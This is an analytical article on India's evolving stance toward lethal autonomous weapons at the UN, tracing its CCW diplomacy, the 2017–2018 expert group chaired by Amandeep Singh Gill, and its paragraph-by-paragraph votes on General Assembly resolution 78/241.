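# India's position on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations

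## The two UN forums and India's record on weapons treaties

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2013 governments have discussed whether such weapons need new international rules, mainly in Geneva among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2023 they have also addressed the question in New York, through resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly. India takes part in both forums but considers Geneva the right one. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, it nevertheless went from voting against the first resolution on LAWS in 2023 to abstaining on the second in 2024 and voting for the third in 2025. India may have changed its position, the texts may have changed, or both. Each forum's power over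 states that disagree, and India's record on earlier weapons treaties, help to show which.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

American warships have carried the Phalanx since 1978. It is a rapid-firing gun that fires at incoming anti-ship missiles without needing a sailor to select each one. Its sensors and computer search for missiles, evaluate and track them, fire, and assess whether the target is destroyed, according to *Command and Ctrl* (2016), a brief from the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi.

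Whether the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. Reddy (2016), in *India and the Challenge of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes a 2012 US Defense Department directive that covers any weapon able to select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. The Phalanx fits that description. Britain gave a much stricter definition at a CCW meeting in April 2016, according to Wareham (2016) in *Report on Activities*. It said that a fully autonomous weapon would have to understand what a commander intends and why, and that the discussion should exclude existing highly automated weapons. Neither the Phalanx nor any other weapon in service meets the British definition. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a ban, and kept detailed notes of the early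 meetings.

States care how LAWS are defined because the definition determines which weapons a treaty would cover. A low threshold for autonomy would include weapons that navies already rely on, while a high one would cover nothing that exists. More than a dozen states told the 2016 meeting that LAWS did not yet exist. India declined to give a definition at that meeting and called the proposed ones "self-serving" because, in its view, their sponsors wanted either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them.

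When India did offer its own definition, it was closer to Britain's. Ray's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* reports that in March 2019 the Indian delegation listed five characteristics, including complex self-learning, but India (2019) added that the lack of a definition should not hold up progress. The definition in the Permanent Mission of India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) drops the learning requirement but is still narrow. A system counts only if it identifies, selects and engages a target without human involvement or supervision at any step, and only if it is both designed to be lethal and used that way. A Phalanx supervised by a crew would not count.

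### Consensus in Geneva, majorities in New York

The CCW is a framework treaty. The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols contain the rules on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States consent to each protocol separately, and a new one takes effect six months after the twentieth state consents to it. The convention had 123 parties in December 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), and has 128 in 2026. India is a party to all five protocols.

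The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and obliges fighters, for instance, to distinguish civilians from combatants. The role of international human rights law, which sets out what states owe to individuals, has been less settled in the Geneva talks.

CCW parties take decisions by consensus, both at their annual meetings and at the Review Conferences they hold about every five years. A proposal passes if nobody objects, so every party has a veto in practice. This veto covers much more than treaty texts. Wareham (2014) pointed out in *Report on Activities* that a single objection could have blocked even the November 2013 agreement to hold a first four-day informal meeting on LAWS. The parties can still agree on new restrictions, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers in advance, but they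 can move only as fast as the most reluctant government allows.

India regards the arrangement as a strength. Varma (2013), in *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma, Permanent Representative of India*, praised the CCW as the only universal forum that "brings together all the main users and producers" of the weapons at issue, and said this gave its rules a better chance of making a difference on the ground. Varma also said that the convention weighs humanitarian concerns against military necessity. Both features would appeal to a government that expects to need a weapon.

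In the General Assembly, by contrast, all 193 UN members have a vote and no single state can block a resolution. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where every member sits, and then to the full Assembly for a second vote. A text passes if a majority of those voting yes or no support it, and abstentions do not count. Assembly resolutions are not binding, but they can request a report, convene talks or even lead to a treaty. When negotiators failed to agree on the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus in 2013, the Assembly adopted the text by vote. A decade later Cuba was still objecting to that "premature vote", as the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it, but those that stay out cannot stop the others from creating it.

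Two procedures reveal more about delegations' positions than the vote totals do. Delegations can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, whether preambular (the grounds for the resolution) or operative (what it decides or requests). They can also give an explanation of vote, a short official statement of their reasons. A delegation can therefore vote yes in the First Committee and still express considerable dissent. At the November 2023 meeting, for example, Iran announced that it would vote for a resolution on ammunition and then went through the parts it had reservations about.

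### Landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade

India's handling of landmines shows how the difference between the forums affects a country with its interests. In 1996 the CCW parties revised their protocol on mines. The revised version, Amended Protocol II, leaves anti-personnel mines legal but restricts them. For example, they must be detectable, and those laid outside marked and guarded areas must destroy or deactivate themselves after a time. States could delay meeting some of these requirements until December 2007.

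Governments and campaigners who wanted to eliminate the mines considered this too weak. Canada started a separate negotiation outside the CCW, known as the Ottawa Process. It produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

India has joined Amended Protocol II but not the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Its delegate told the First Committee in November 2023 that the protocol takes account of the defence requirements of states, "especially those with long borders". The Permanent Mission of India (2014) had used almost the same words in the same committee. India reports that it no longer produces non-detectable mines and has made all its anti-personnel mines detectable, and it observes a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines. It says it supports their eventual elimination, which it links to the availability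 of effective and affordable alternatives. It attends the ban treaty's meetings as an observer, and in 2023 it abstained on the General Assembly's resolution about the treaty.

In Geneva, India faced rules on which mines it could lay and how, and it could have refused any text that left its borders exposed. The Ottawa Process gave no such protection to a state that wanted to keep its mines, so India could only decline to sign, as China, Russia and the United States also did. Reddy takes these absences as evidence that a ban without the major powers has limited effect. That seems right on the battlefield, but the treaty still seems to put some pressure on states outside it, since India's delegates continue to justify their abstention in public.

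Efforts to restrict cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over an area, followed a similar course. After the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to deal with them, Norway led a separate process that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. India stayed outside it and hoped for a CCW protocol instead, but that attempt collapsed in 2011 because of the consensus rule that usually shields India. Varma (2014), in *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma Permanent Representative of India*, called the failure "disappointing and a missed opportunity".

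India abstains on the Assembly's resolutions supporting the cluster munitions convention, and it abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty resolution in 2023. It argued that its own export controls already meet the Arms Trade Treaty's objectives and that it was keeping the treaty under review in light of its defence, security and foreign policy interests. India has thus stayed outside all three treaties while abstaining on the resolutions about them, so its vote against the LAWS resolution in 2023 was a stronger step.

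### India's first statements on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2016

India first spoke publicly about LAWS on 30 October 2013, according to Wareham. Two weeks later, at the CCW's annual meeting, Varma supported an informal meeting of experts that would allow an open exchange "without prejudice to any viewpoint".

At that meeting, in May 2014, India was less guarded than its later reputation suggests. According to Wareham's summary, its delegation remarked that some of the countries developing these weapons were also active supporters of the CCW, which "leads to interesting questions". It then said one possible approach was to examine whether the weapons met the criteria of existing international law and to consider a ban or moratorium. This fell well short of endorsing a ban, and Wareham listed India with the states whose statements gave no national position, not with the five that called for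 a ban.

India's worries are clearer in the texts its mission published. In November 2014 Varma asked for stronger controls on armed conflict "in a manner that does not widen the technology gap amongst states", and wanted to avoid encouraging governments to settle disputes by force merely because one side could expect fewer casualties. The reasoning is that a government that risks machines instead of soldiers faces fewer political consequences for fighting, and may fight more readily. Varma (2015), in *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma, Permanent Representative of India*, repeated both points a year later with small changes in wording. Wareham noted that India added in April 2016 that it saw a "high predisposition towards escalation" between evenly matched opponents.

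The phrase about the technology gap has two possible meanings. Autonomous weapons could widen the gap by giving their owners an unmatched advantage. Controls could also widen it if they stopped further development after the leading powers had built what they needed. India's sentence applies the condition to the controls, and the second reading also fits the country's history. Reddy connects India's approach to arms control with its refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and asks the rest to forgo them. The Observer Research Foundation offered a more strategic explanation, that India was hedging and trying to preserve its conventional superiority in the region until such weapons arrived. This is an analyst's inference about motive, from a brief that urged India to develop the weapons itself, and Varma's published statements from these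 years do not explicitly mention such an aim.

India urged patience about next steps. In *Statement by PR to CD at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Varma (2015) told the April 2015 meeting that "it may be prudent not to jump to definitive conclusions". States still disagreed widely about "meaningful human control", the standard many of them wanted to apply. Varma doubted that anyone could yet distinguish control from oversight, review or judgement, or say when a modified weapon becomes a new one. Varma also pointed to the "inexorable march of technology, in particular of dual use nature", meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, and called the CCW a "relevant and acceptable framework" for the subject.

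Ray goes further, writing that India consistently warned the CCW against "premature, unnecessary" prohibitions and against stigmatizing the related technologies. Ray does not date those phrases, and neither appears in Varma's CCW statements on LAWS of November 2013, November 2014, April 2015 or November 2015. The Permanent Mission of India explicitly raised the concern about stigma in its interventions of March 2025, where it warned that legal obligations on design and development would stall innovation. The earlier statements express caution and mention dual-use technology, and the later objection could have developed from these.

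India questioned the governments that thought existing law was sufficient. At the April 2016 meeting, Britain argued that a pre-emptive ban was unnecessary as long as states reviewed the legality of new weapons before using them. India observed that not all states conduct such reviews, and asked those that do how often they had rejected a weapon. It also stressed the ethical and human rights dimension of the subject, according to Wareham.

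Delegates at that meeting agreed to recommend replacing the informal talks with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Russia thought more formal discussions were premature but did not block the text. India accepted a reference to weapons reviews after securing the words "in the context of LAWS". By September, the group had widespread support at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, according to *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele, 2016).

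The Fifth Review Conference created the expert group on 16 December 2016 and opened it to all parties. Under the recommendations from April, the group would identify the characteristics of LAWS, develop a working definition and explore options. Many states had wanted about six weeks of meetings over two years, but the conference granted ten days in 2017. Campaigners read the decision differently. Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) noted that earlier CCW expert groups had led to negotiations on binding protocols, while Wareham had already complained in June that a group asked to produce "options" lacked urgency. India welcomed the outcome and had a particular stake in it because the conference had chosen an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, to chair the group.

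## India in the chair of the Geneva expert group, 2017 and 2018

In December 2016, the Review Conference named Amandeep Singh Gill chair of the expert group. He had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing arms control forum in Geneva, for about a month. According to the Permanent Mission of India's biography, *Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill*, he had headed the foreign ministry's disarmament division from 2013 to 2016, when India made its first statements on LAWS. He also had an engineering degree and a doctorate on nuclear learning in multilateral forums.

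Arun Mohan Sukumar of the Observer Research Foundation, writing in The Wire, an Indian news site, attributed the choice to India's predictable record on disarmament and export controls. It also helped that none of the five permanent members of the Security Council objected. Sukumar thought India now needed to work out what it wanted, since officials in New Delhi had hardly discussed AI in warfare. He also warned India against steering the group towards one camp, and recalled that it had given way to American pressure in votes on Iran's nuclear programme.

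Reddy (2017), in *India Has an Opportunity to Shape the Future of War*, expected the chair to frame the debate around India's concerns about compatibility with international law, international security, the technology gap and a greater readiness to use force. Reddy thought a pre-emptive ban was probably out of the question because India would not give up a chance to catch up with more advanced states. He recommended rules on when states may use lethal autonomous weapons and a ban on selling the technology to non-state actors.

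Formally, the chair did not speak for India, though both writers treated the position partly as an Indian asset. A chair looks for wording that every delegation can accept, and India had a separate delegation to speak for it. Gill wrote that he chaired the group "on behalf of 125 states party" to the convention.

### Why the group met only in November 2017

The Review Conference had granted the group ten days of meetings in 2017, but it met for only five. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the first session was due on 24–28 April if the finances were in order by 1 March, and otherwise on 21–25 August, with a second session in November. The April session did not take place because of a lack of money. On 30 May Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador presiding over the CCW that year, cancelled the August session for the same reason.

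The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017) blamed the delay on unpaid contributions. Brazil owed 86 percent of the arrears across four humanitarian disarmament treaties, including the CCW, and had last paid its CCW share in 2010. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, add that UN accounting rules required a meeting to be fully funded in advance, so a few states in arrears could block it for everyone. By November Brazil was one of 22 states calling for a ban, so governments opposed to regulation do not appear to have caused the delay.

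### November 2017: putting off the definition

Teicher (2025), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, counted 86 countries at the first session, from 13 to 17 November. The 2016 recommendations had put the characteristics of LAWS and a working definition at the top of the group's tasks. Gill, who had circulated a "food-for-thought paper" in September, instead organised the week around technology, military effects, and law and ethics. Davis and Verbruggen explain that he wanted to avoid the deadlock over definitions and build a shared understanding of the underlying issues first.

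*CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reports that Israel thought it was too early even to try to define the weapons, while Britain thought it was too early to ban them before they were defined. Together, these positions ruled out a ban indefinitely. India had called the proposed definitions "self-serving" in 2016, so Gill's method suited his government, but the deadlock would have given a chair from almost any country reason to try it.

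The session opened with a general exchange of views, followed by a panel of AI specialists, among them Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus and Gautam Shroff of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services. Their predictions differed, but according to Davis and Verbruggen none thought a ban was likely to hinder civilian AI. Even so, the fear that it would later shaped the group's conclusions. On the second day, the panel on military effects found wide agreement that humans must keep some control, especially over selecting and engaging targets, but no agreement on what this control consists of. In the legal debate all states accepted that international humanitarian law applies to LAWS, but they disagreed about human rights law.

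Delegates discussed Gill's paper on the third day and the way ahead on the fourth. A last panel on cross-cutting questions followed on Friday. Many states still asked for a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In his summary, Gill said states had not reached one because they disagreed about whether to include weapons already in service, whether to cover defensive systems, and how to separate fully from partly autonomous weapons.

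The report's conclusions were modest. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* (2017), it concluded that international humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that the group's work should not hamper civilian research. It recommended that the group continue for ten days in 2018, covering human-machine interaction and policy options. Campaigners quoted in Common Dreams' *These Will Be Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2017) objected to "a roll-over of the unambitious mandate". Acheson (2017), in *In pursuit of the unizonk*, called the prospect "a bit frustrating" for the majority of states. The CCW parties accepted the recommendation the following week and kept Gill as chair, "without prejudice to the principle of geographical rotation".

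### The two sessions of 2018

In April 2018 the group discussed, in a fixed order, which systems were at issue, what part humans should play, what military uses were likely and, only on the last day, what to do about the systems. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) describes how Gill handled the definition this time. Delegates compared four ways of characterising LAWS but did not produce a definition. They could set aside irrelevant characteristics, compile a master list of characteristics and test each one, ask which decisions pass to machines and who answers for them, or begin from the consequences they wanted or feared.

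Gill treated the dispute over human control in a similar way. The United States preferred "appropriate" human judgement, and many others preferred "meaningful" human control. Gill listed the rival terms so that delegations could combine them into phrases such as "ensuring sufficient human supervision" or "maintaining meaningful human control", and let the discussion continue without settling on one. At the end of the week he concluded that the human element had become a central consideration "regardless of how it is worded".

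He also asked the April panel whether a complete loss of human control could ever be acceptable. Dominique Lambert, a Belgian philosopher of science, answered that nobody can hold a machine accountable or punish it. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, who directs a Russian robotics institute, asked whether it was better to let a human operator make a fatal mistake or to use a smart weapon that would kill fewer people. Mary Cummings, an American professor, thought LAWS would discriminate far better than humans once engineers had solved the problems of computer perception, but worried about how anyone would certify them. In August, Shroff cautioned that deep learning systems that are otherwise highly accurate still make glaring errors with great confidence.

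The second session, from 27 to 31 August, began with that panel on military applications and then returned to definition, human control and options. Its report, the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), contains the two longest-lasting results, a scheme of human control and a list of principles.

### Where humans exercise control

In April, Gill had shown delegates a diagram, the "sunrise" slide, with four stages in a weapon's life at which people can exercise control. Delegations suggested adding a stage before development and another after use, and the August version has six "touch points".

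One weapon that delegations presented, an anti-tank artillery round, illustrates the scheme. It releases two munitions over an area a human has selected. Each munition scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target, and otherwise destroys itself. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years. The table's entries on legal review, target area and abort come from the presentation, and the others follow from what each stage involves.

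| Touch point | The anti-tank round |
|---|---|
| 0. Political direction in the pre-development phase | A government decides it wants a round that finds tanks by itself |
| 1. Research and development | Engineers decide which heat and radar signals count as a target |
| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Testers check the sensors, and lawyers in two states approve the weapon |
| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | Commanders train crews and decide when they may use it |
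| 4. Use and abort | A human selects the target area, but nobody can abort after release |
| 5. Post-use assessment | Officers establish what the munitions hit and who is answerable |

This weapon fails if the test is whether an operator can still stop an attack, but it may well pass if control at the earlier stages also counts. The presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive warhead. Some delegations insisted that spreading control over several stages "does not mean a dilution of responsibility". That may be true, but it does not help a civilian who walks into the area after the munitions are released. The group's agreed text is weak on this point, since human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation only "to the extent possible or feasible".

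### The ten possible guiding principles

In August the group also affirmed ten "possible guiding principles", lettered (a) to (j), "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

Four of the principles deal with law and responsibility. Under (a), international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including any future LAWS. Under (b), humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons throughout the weapon's life cycle, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Principle (c) extends accountability to developing and deploying weapons, and lists "a responsible chain of human command and control" as one way to ensure it. Under (d), states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Principle (d) closely follows Article 36 of a 1977 protocol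 to the Geneva Conventions. India is not a party to that protocol, and the principle's opening words, "in accordance with States' obligations", do not specify what non-parties must do.

Under principle (e), states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the danger that the weapons will spread or reach terrorist groups. Under principle (f), risk assessments and measures to reduce risk should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.

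Three more principles concern attitudes to the technology. Under (g), states should consider how it could help them uphold international humanitarian law, an idea the United States had pressed in a working paper on humanitarian benefits. Under (h), policymakers should not anthropomorphize it. This supports (b), because people who imagine that a machine "decides" will more readily blame it. Under (i), nothing done in the CCW should hamper "progress in or access to peaceful uses" of intelligent autonomous technologies.

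Under principle (j), the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the subject because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. This principle was relevant to the later dispute over whether the General Assembly should also take up LAWS.

Only principles (b), (c) and (d) contain the word "must". None of the ten prohibits a weapon or requires human control over target selection, although Gill's summary records that delegations generally saw human control as a core concept. The principles mostly restate law that states had already accepted.

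Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the group in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). That year the group added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction, which took up the idea, behind Gill's slide, that control can take different forms at different stages. The CCW parties endorsed all eleven principles in November 2019, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*.

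### What India's delegation said

Bedavyasa Mohanty, an Indian researcher who observed the November 2017 session, reported on it in The Wire under the headline *Amidst Calls for a Ban, India Leads the Debate*. The headline conflates the chair with the country, but the article distinguishes between them. India's delegation advised balancing the lethality of these weapons with military necessity, which Mohanty interpreted as a decision to wait and watch.

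The delegation said little else in public. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) and *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) list India as speaking once in November 2017, once in April 2018, and in August 2018 on definition, human control and policy options. India is not listed among the speakers for the two days in August when delegations went through the draft report, though China, Russia, the United States, Austria and Chile spoke repeatedly. The Indian delegation may have held back because the chair was Indian, or because it was content with the draft.

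The Non-Aligned Movement, to which India belongs, proposed a legally binding instrument to regulate LAWS, while India's own delegation urged patience. I would put more weight on the national statement, because a bloc's statement is a poor guide to what each member would sign.

The outcome suited India fairly well. Principle (j) contains the balance with military necessity that India's delegation had asked for in 2017 and that Varma had praised in 2013. Principle (i) addresses India's concern about dual-use technology, and the word "access" matters to a country that fears exclusion. But the principles omit two of the four concerns that Reddy expected to frame the debate. They don't mention the technology gap between states, and the worry that LAWS make force easier to use appears only in a separate list of risks that delegations raised. There is also little reason to think Gill wrote India's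 preferences into the text, since many delegations wanted to protect civilian technology and any of them could have blocked wording they disliked.

### Principles in place of negotiations

Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted the group to start negotiating in 2019 on a legally binding instrument "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". Germany suggested a more modest mandate, to agree on options for an outcome document. Other delegations saw no need for new legal measures. Because consensus was required, the group endorsed neither proposal and recommended only another ten days of meetings.

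UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, from a British association that supports the UN, says delegates approved the report at 1.15 in the morning on an unofficial sixth day, after gruelling negotiations. In April, Wareham had seen "significant convergence on the urgent need to negotiate", but two years of work had not produced the protocol banning the weapons that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) had hoped for.

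Gill had set himself a different standard in The Hindu's *The AI battlefield* (2017), published on the day the group first met. He argued that, with the major powers so distrustful of one another, intergovernmental forums "remain the only way to extend norms across the globe". He proposed "distributed technology governance", in which international norms, national regulation and industry self-regulation each take account of the others. Broad principles make sense as the top layer of such a system because governments and companies would fill in the detail. Delegations took a similar view in August 2018 when they called the principles an "early harvest".

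The case for this approach rests on the CCW's membership. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, points out that the CCW's parties include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties. I find this only partly persuasive, because having those powers present is valuable if they accept new limits, and in 2018 they accepted very few.

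Governments were still drafting in 2025, but they were also still using wording that Gill's group had supplied in the 2018 principles. Gjorgjinski drew an agenda item from the principles' opening paragraph in 2019, and the group considered them again in 2021. The United Nations' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, repeats the core of principle (b) almost word for word, but replaces "human responsibility" with a list of who is responsible: states, parties to armed conflict, and individuals. It also adds measures that the 2018 principles lacked, such as realistic simulations during testing and steps against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

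## The vote against resolution 78/241 in 2023

In 2018 Austria failed to persuade the expert group in Geneva to negotiate a binding instrument on human control. On 11 October 2023 it submitted the draft of the first General Assembly resolution on LAWS. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), had 27 sponsors, including Germany, Mexico, the Philippines and Sri Lanka.

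In the four operative paragraphs of resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly stressed "the urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, "in particular through" the Geneva expert group. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them within a year, and to invite views from the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. It also put the subject on the agenda of its next session. The resolution does not ban any weapons, open treaty talks or set a date for such talks.

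The resolution's supporters still hoped it would lead to a treaty. In July 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had urged states to adopt one by 2026, and the resolution's preamble recognises his efforts. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2023) called a resolution "vital for making progress towards an international framework" and, in its account of the First Committee vote, welcomed the agenda item as "a further platform" for action. A government that wanted to keep discussion of the subject in Geneva therefore had some reason to worry about a request for a report.

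The First Committee adopted the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka voted in favour, leaving India isolated in its own region. The full General Assembly dealt with most of that year's disarmament texts earlier in December but postponed six because of their budget implications, according to the United Nations. It adopted this one on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The Assembly's voting record shows that Niger switched to abstaining and that 26 members did not vote, which accounts for most of the drop in support.

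### India's votes on single paragraphs

Before the Committee voted on the whole draft, it voted separately on eleven of the thirteen paragraphs. The meeting record, UN General Assembly (2023), lists how each state voted. China, which abstained on the whole draft, is a useful comparison for India and Russia. Totals are in the order yes, no, abstain.

| Paragraph | Subject | India | Russia | China | Total |
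|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | International law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons systems | No | Abstained | Abstained | 148–1–12 |
| Preambular 3 | New military technology raises serious challenges | Yes | Abstained | Yes | 151–0–11 |
| Preambular 4 | Effects on global security and regional stability | No | Abstained | Abstained | 149–1–13 |
| Preambular 6 | A Human Rights Council resolution on military technology | No | No | Abstained | 148–5–8 |
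| Preambular 7 | Conferences hosted by individual states | Abstained | No | Abstained | 147–4–11 |
| Preambular 8 | Contributions from UN bodies, the Red Cross, campaigners and others | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | 152–0–12 |
| Preambular 9 | The Secretary-General's efforts | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | 152–0–13 |
| Operative 1 | Urgent need to address the weapons | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | 154–0–12 |
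| Operative 2 | Report on states' views | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | 150–0–16 |
| Operative 3 | Views from outside governments | Abstained | No | Abstained | 152–3–9 |
| Operative 4 | Place on the next session's agenda | Abstained | No | Abstained | 154–3–9 |

India voted against three paragraphs, all in the preamble, and against none of the operative paragraphs. It voted exactly as China did on the other eight paragraphs. A delegation's votes on individual paragraphs need not determine its final vote, but India's look like those of an abstaining state with three strong objections to the wording.

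India was the only country to vote against preambular paragraphs 1 and 4. The United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) shows that one state, presumably India, again opposed each of them in December, but it gives only vote totals, not countries' names.

Paragraph 1 affirms that the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and international human rights law apply to "autonomous weapons systems". India accepts that humanitarian law applies, so it probably objected to the reference to human rights law, the missing word "lethal", or both. The human rights reference is the more likely reason, because India also voted against paragraph 6, which only notes a resolution that the Human Rights Council had adopted by consensus. According to Wareham, India stressed the human rights dimension of the subject in April 2016, so its position on this point seems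 to have hardened.

The vote on paragraph 4 is odder because India had earlier warned of similar dangers. The paragraph lists as risks an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to non-state actors. India had raised the threshold problem in 2014 and 2015 and warned of escalation in 2016. Its explanation of vote shows that it objected to how the paragraph framed these dangers.

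### The reasons India gave

After the Committee adopted the draft, India's delegate explained the vote in six sentences. The delegate first said that India considered the CCW the appropriate place to discuss LAWS because it aims to balance military necessity and humanitarian imperatives. Varma had made the same case in 2013. The argument is incomplete as an objection to this text, because the Assembly welcomed the work of the CCW's expert group and singled the group out as the main channel for action. Poland also preferred the CCW, but it found the link to the group satisfactory and voted yes. Türkiye appreciated the amendments that had strengthened the link but still saw a risk of a competing process, and it abstained.

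The delegate then said that states should build on the group's substantial work and develop common understandings, particularly on definitions and characteristics. In 2019 India had said that the lack of a definition should not hold up progress. The two statements are compatible if India wanted work on definitions to continue alongside other work. But states had been discussing definitions in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on one, and a state that makes definitions the priority there is probably in no hurry to make progress.

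India also objected to broadening the subject beyond LAWS, and emphasized the word "lethal". The resolution has the word in its title, but several paragraphs refer only to "autonomous weapons systems". China said that these were two different concepts and that confusing them would make consensus harder. Israel feared that dropping lethality would overcomplicate the talks and slow them down. Without the word, rules could cover systems built to destroy equipment, such as a gun that shoots down missiles. In the report that the resolution requested, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), several states opposed the word, arguing that it has no basis in humanitarian law because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon. The report also notes that non-lethal force can violate that law.

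India gave "regional stability" as its example of unwelcome broadening, saying there was "no agreement let alone consensus" on the concept. This explains its vote on paragraph 4. India could accept a general discussion of escalation and still resist language that invites the Assembly to consider particular regions, including its own. The delegate did not make this argument, objecting only that the concept lacked agreement.

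The last reason was that parallel mandates and processes duplicate effort and resources. South Africa raised much the same objection. It said that CCW parties had already made their views known and that the Secretary-General's report would be expensive, so it abstained on operative paragraph 2, but it voted for the resolution as a whole. India also abstained on that paragraph, then voted against the resolution.

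India's delegate did not argue for or against a treaty. The delegate also did not mention human rights law, although India had just voted against two paragraphs that referred to human rights. Iran and Russia both openly criticised such references.

### Russia, the United States and China

Russia also objected to the choice of forum, but went much further. Its delegate called the expert group "the only and best forum" and accused the sponsors of trying to undermine it. Russia opposed any legally binding instrument or moratorium, and said existing law did not need to be adapted to these weapons. It complained that the draft ignored the weapons' benefits, arguing that they could carry out tasks more efficiently than human operators and make fewer errors. It voted against inviting outside views and against returning to the subject the following year.

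The United States voted yes, although its delegate called the CCW "uniquely appropriate" and said Washington did not support a parallel process or anything else that would weaken the expert group's central role. The United States also thought it was too early to negotiate a binding instrument. It voted yes because the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the group's work, and it asked for that report to be balanced and aimed at progress by consensus. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea also preferred the CCW and voted yes.

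So a government could share India's view of the CCW and dislike parallel talks without voting no. China and Israel, which also shared India's complaint about the word "lethal", abstained. India's stated reasons are thus closest to those of the abstaining states, even though it voted with Russia. Russia rejected a binding instrument, but India's delegate did not do so in November 2023.

India may have voted no to signal its opposition early. This was the Assembly's first resolution on LAWS, and a clear refusal might discourage the sponsors from asking for more the next year. Or India may have been unwilling to support a text containing the references to human rights law and regional stability. The paragraph votes fit the second explanation better, because a state whose main aim was to stop a new process would have opposed the agenda item, as Russia did.

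### India's submission to the 2024 report

Although India had voted against the resolution, on 24 May 2024 it sent the Secretary-General a submission of about two pages for the report the resolution had requested. This was India's fullest written position on LAWS up to then. The report includes views from 73 states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*.

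India repeated that the expert group should give priority to clarifying what LAWS are. It said states need to understand and interpret the concepts behind developing and deploying the weapons in the same way, a practical reason it had not given in its explanation of vote. It did not offer its own definition.

India's submission relied on texts the group had already agreed, including the guiding principles, under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The submission itself does not use the words "responsibility" or "accountability". India attached particular importance to the group's 2023 report, which concluded that states must not use a system that is incapable of complying with humanitarian law, and that control is needed to uphold compliance. The report also said that states should train a system's operators and, when necessary, limit its targets and the duration,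 area and scale of its operation. These measures are more concrete than anything in the 2018 principles, and India asked states to acknowledge them and use them as a basis for further work.

Such limits can leave a weapon's operator with far fewer unknowns. For example, an armed drone that may attack only military radars, inside a fixed area and for an hour, is more predictable than one that searches a city all day for vehicles. But the qualifier "when necessary" lets each government judge when the limits are needed.

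India said that military use of the technology must comply with humanitarian law at all times. It did not mention human rights law. It warned against stigmatising emerging technologies, which it said can reduce poverty, especially in developing countries. It also supported the view that these technologies could improve compliance with humanitarian law, an argument the United States had pressed in Geneva years before. That argument is plausible for weapons that hit more precisely, but precision does not help if the system has chosen the wrong target.

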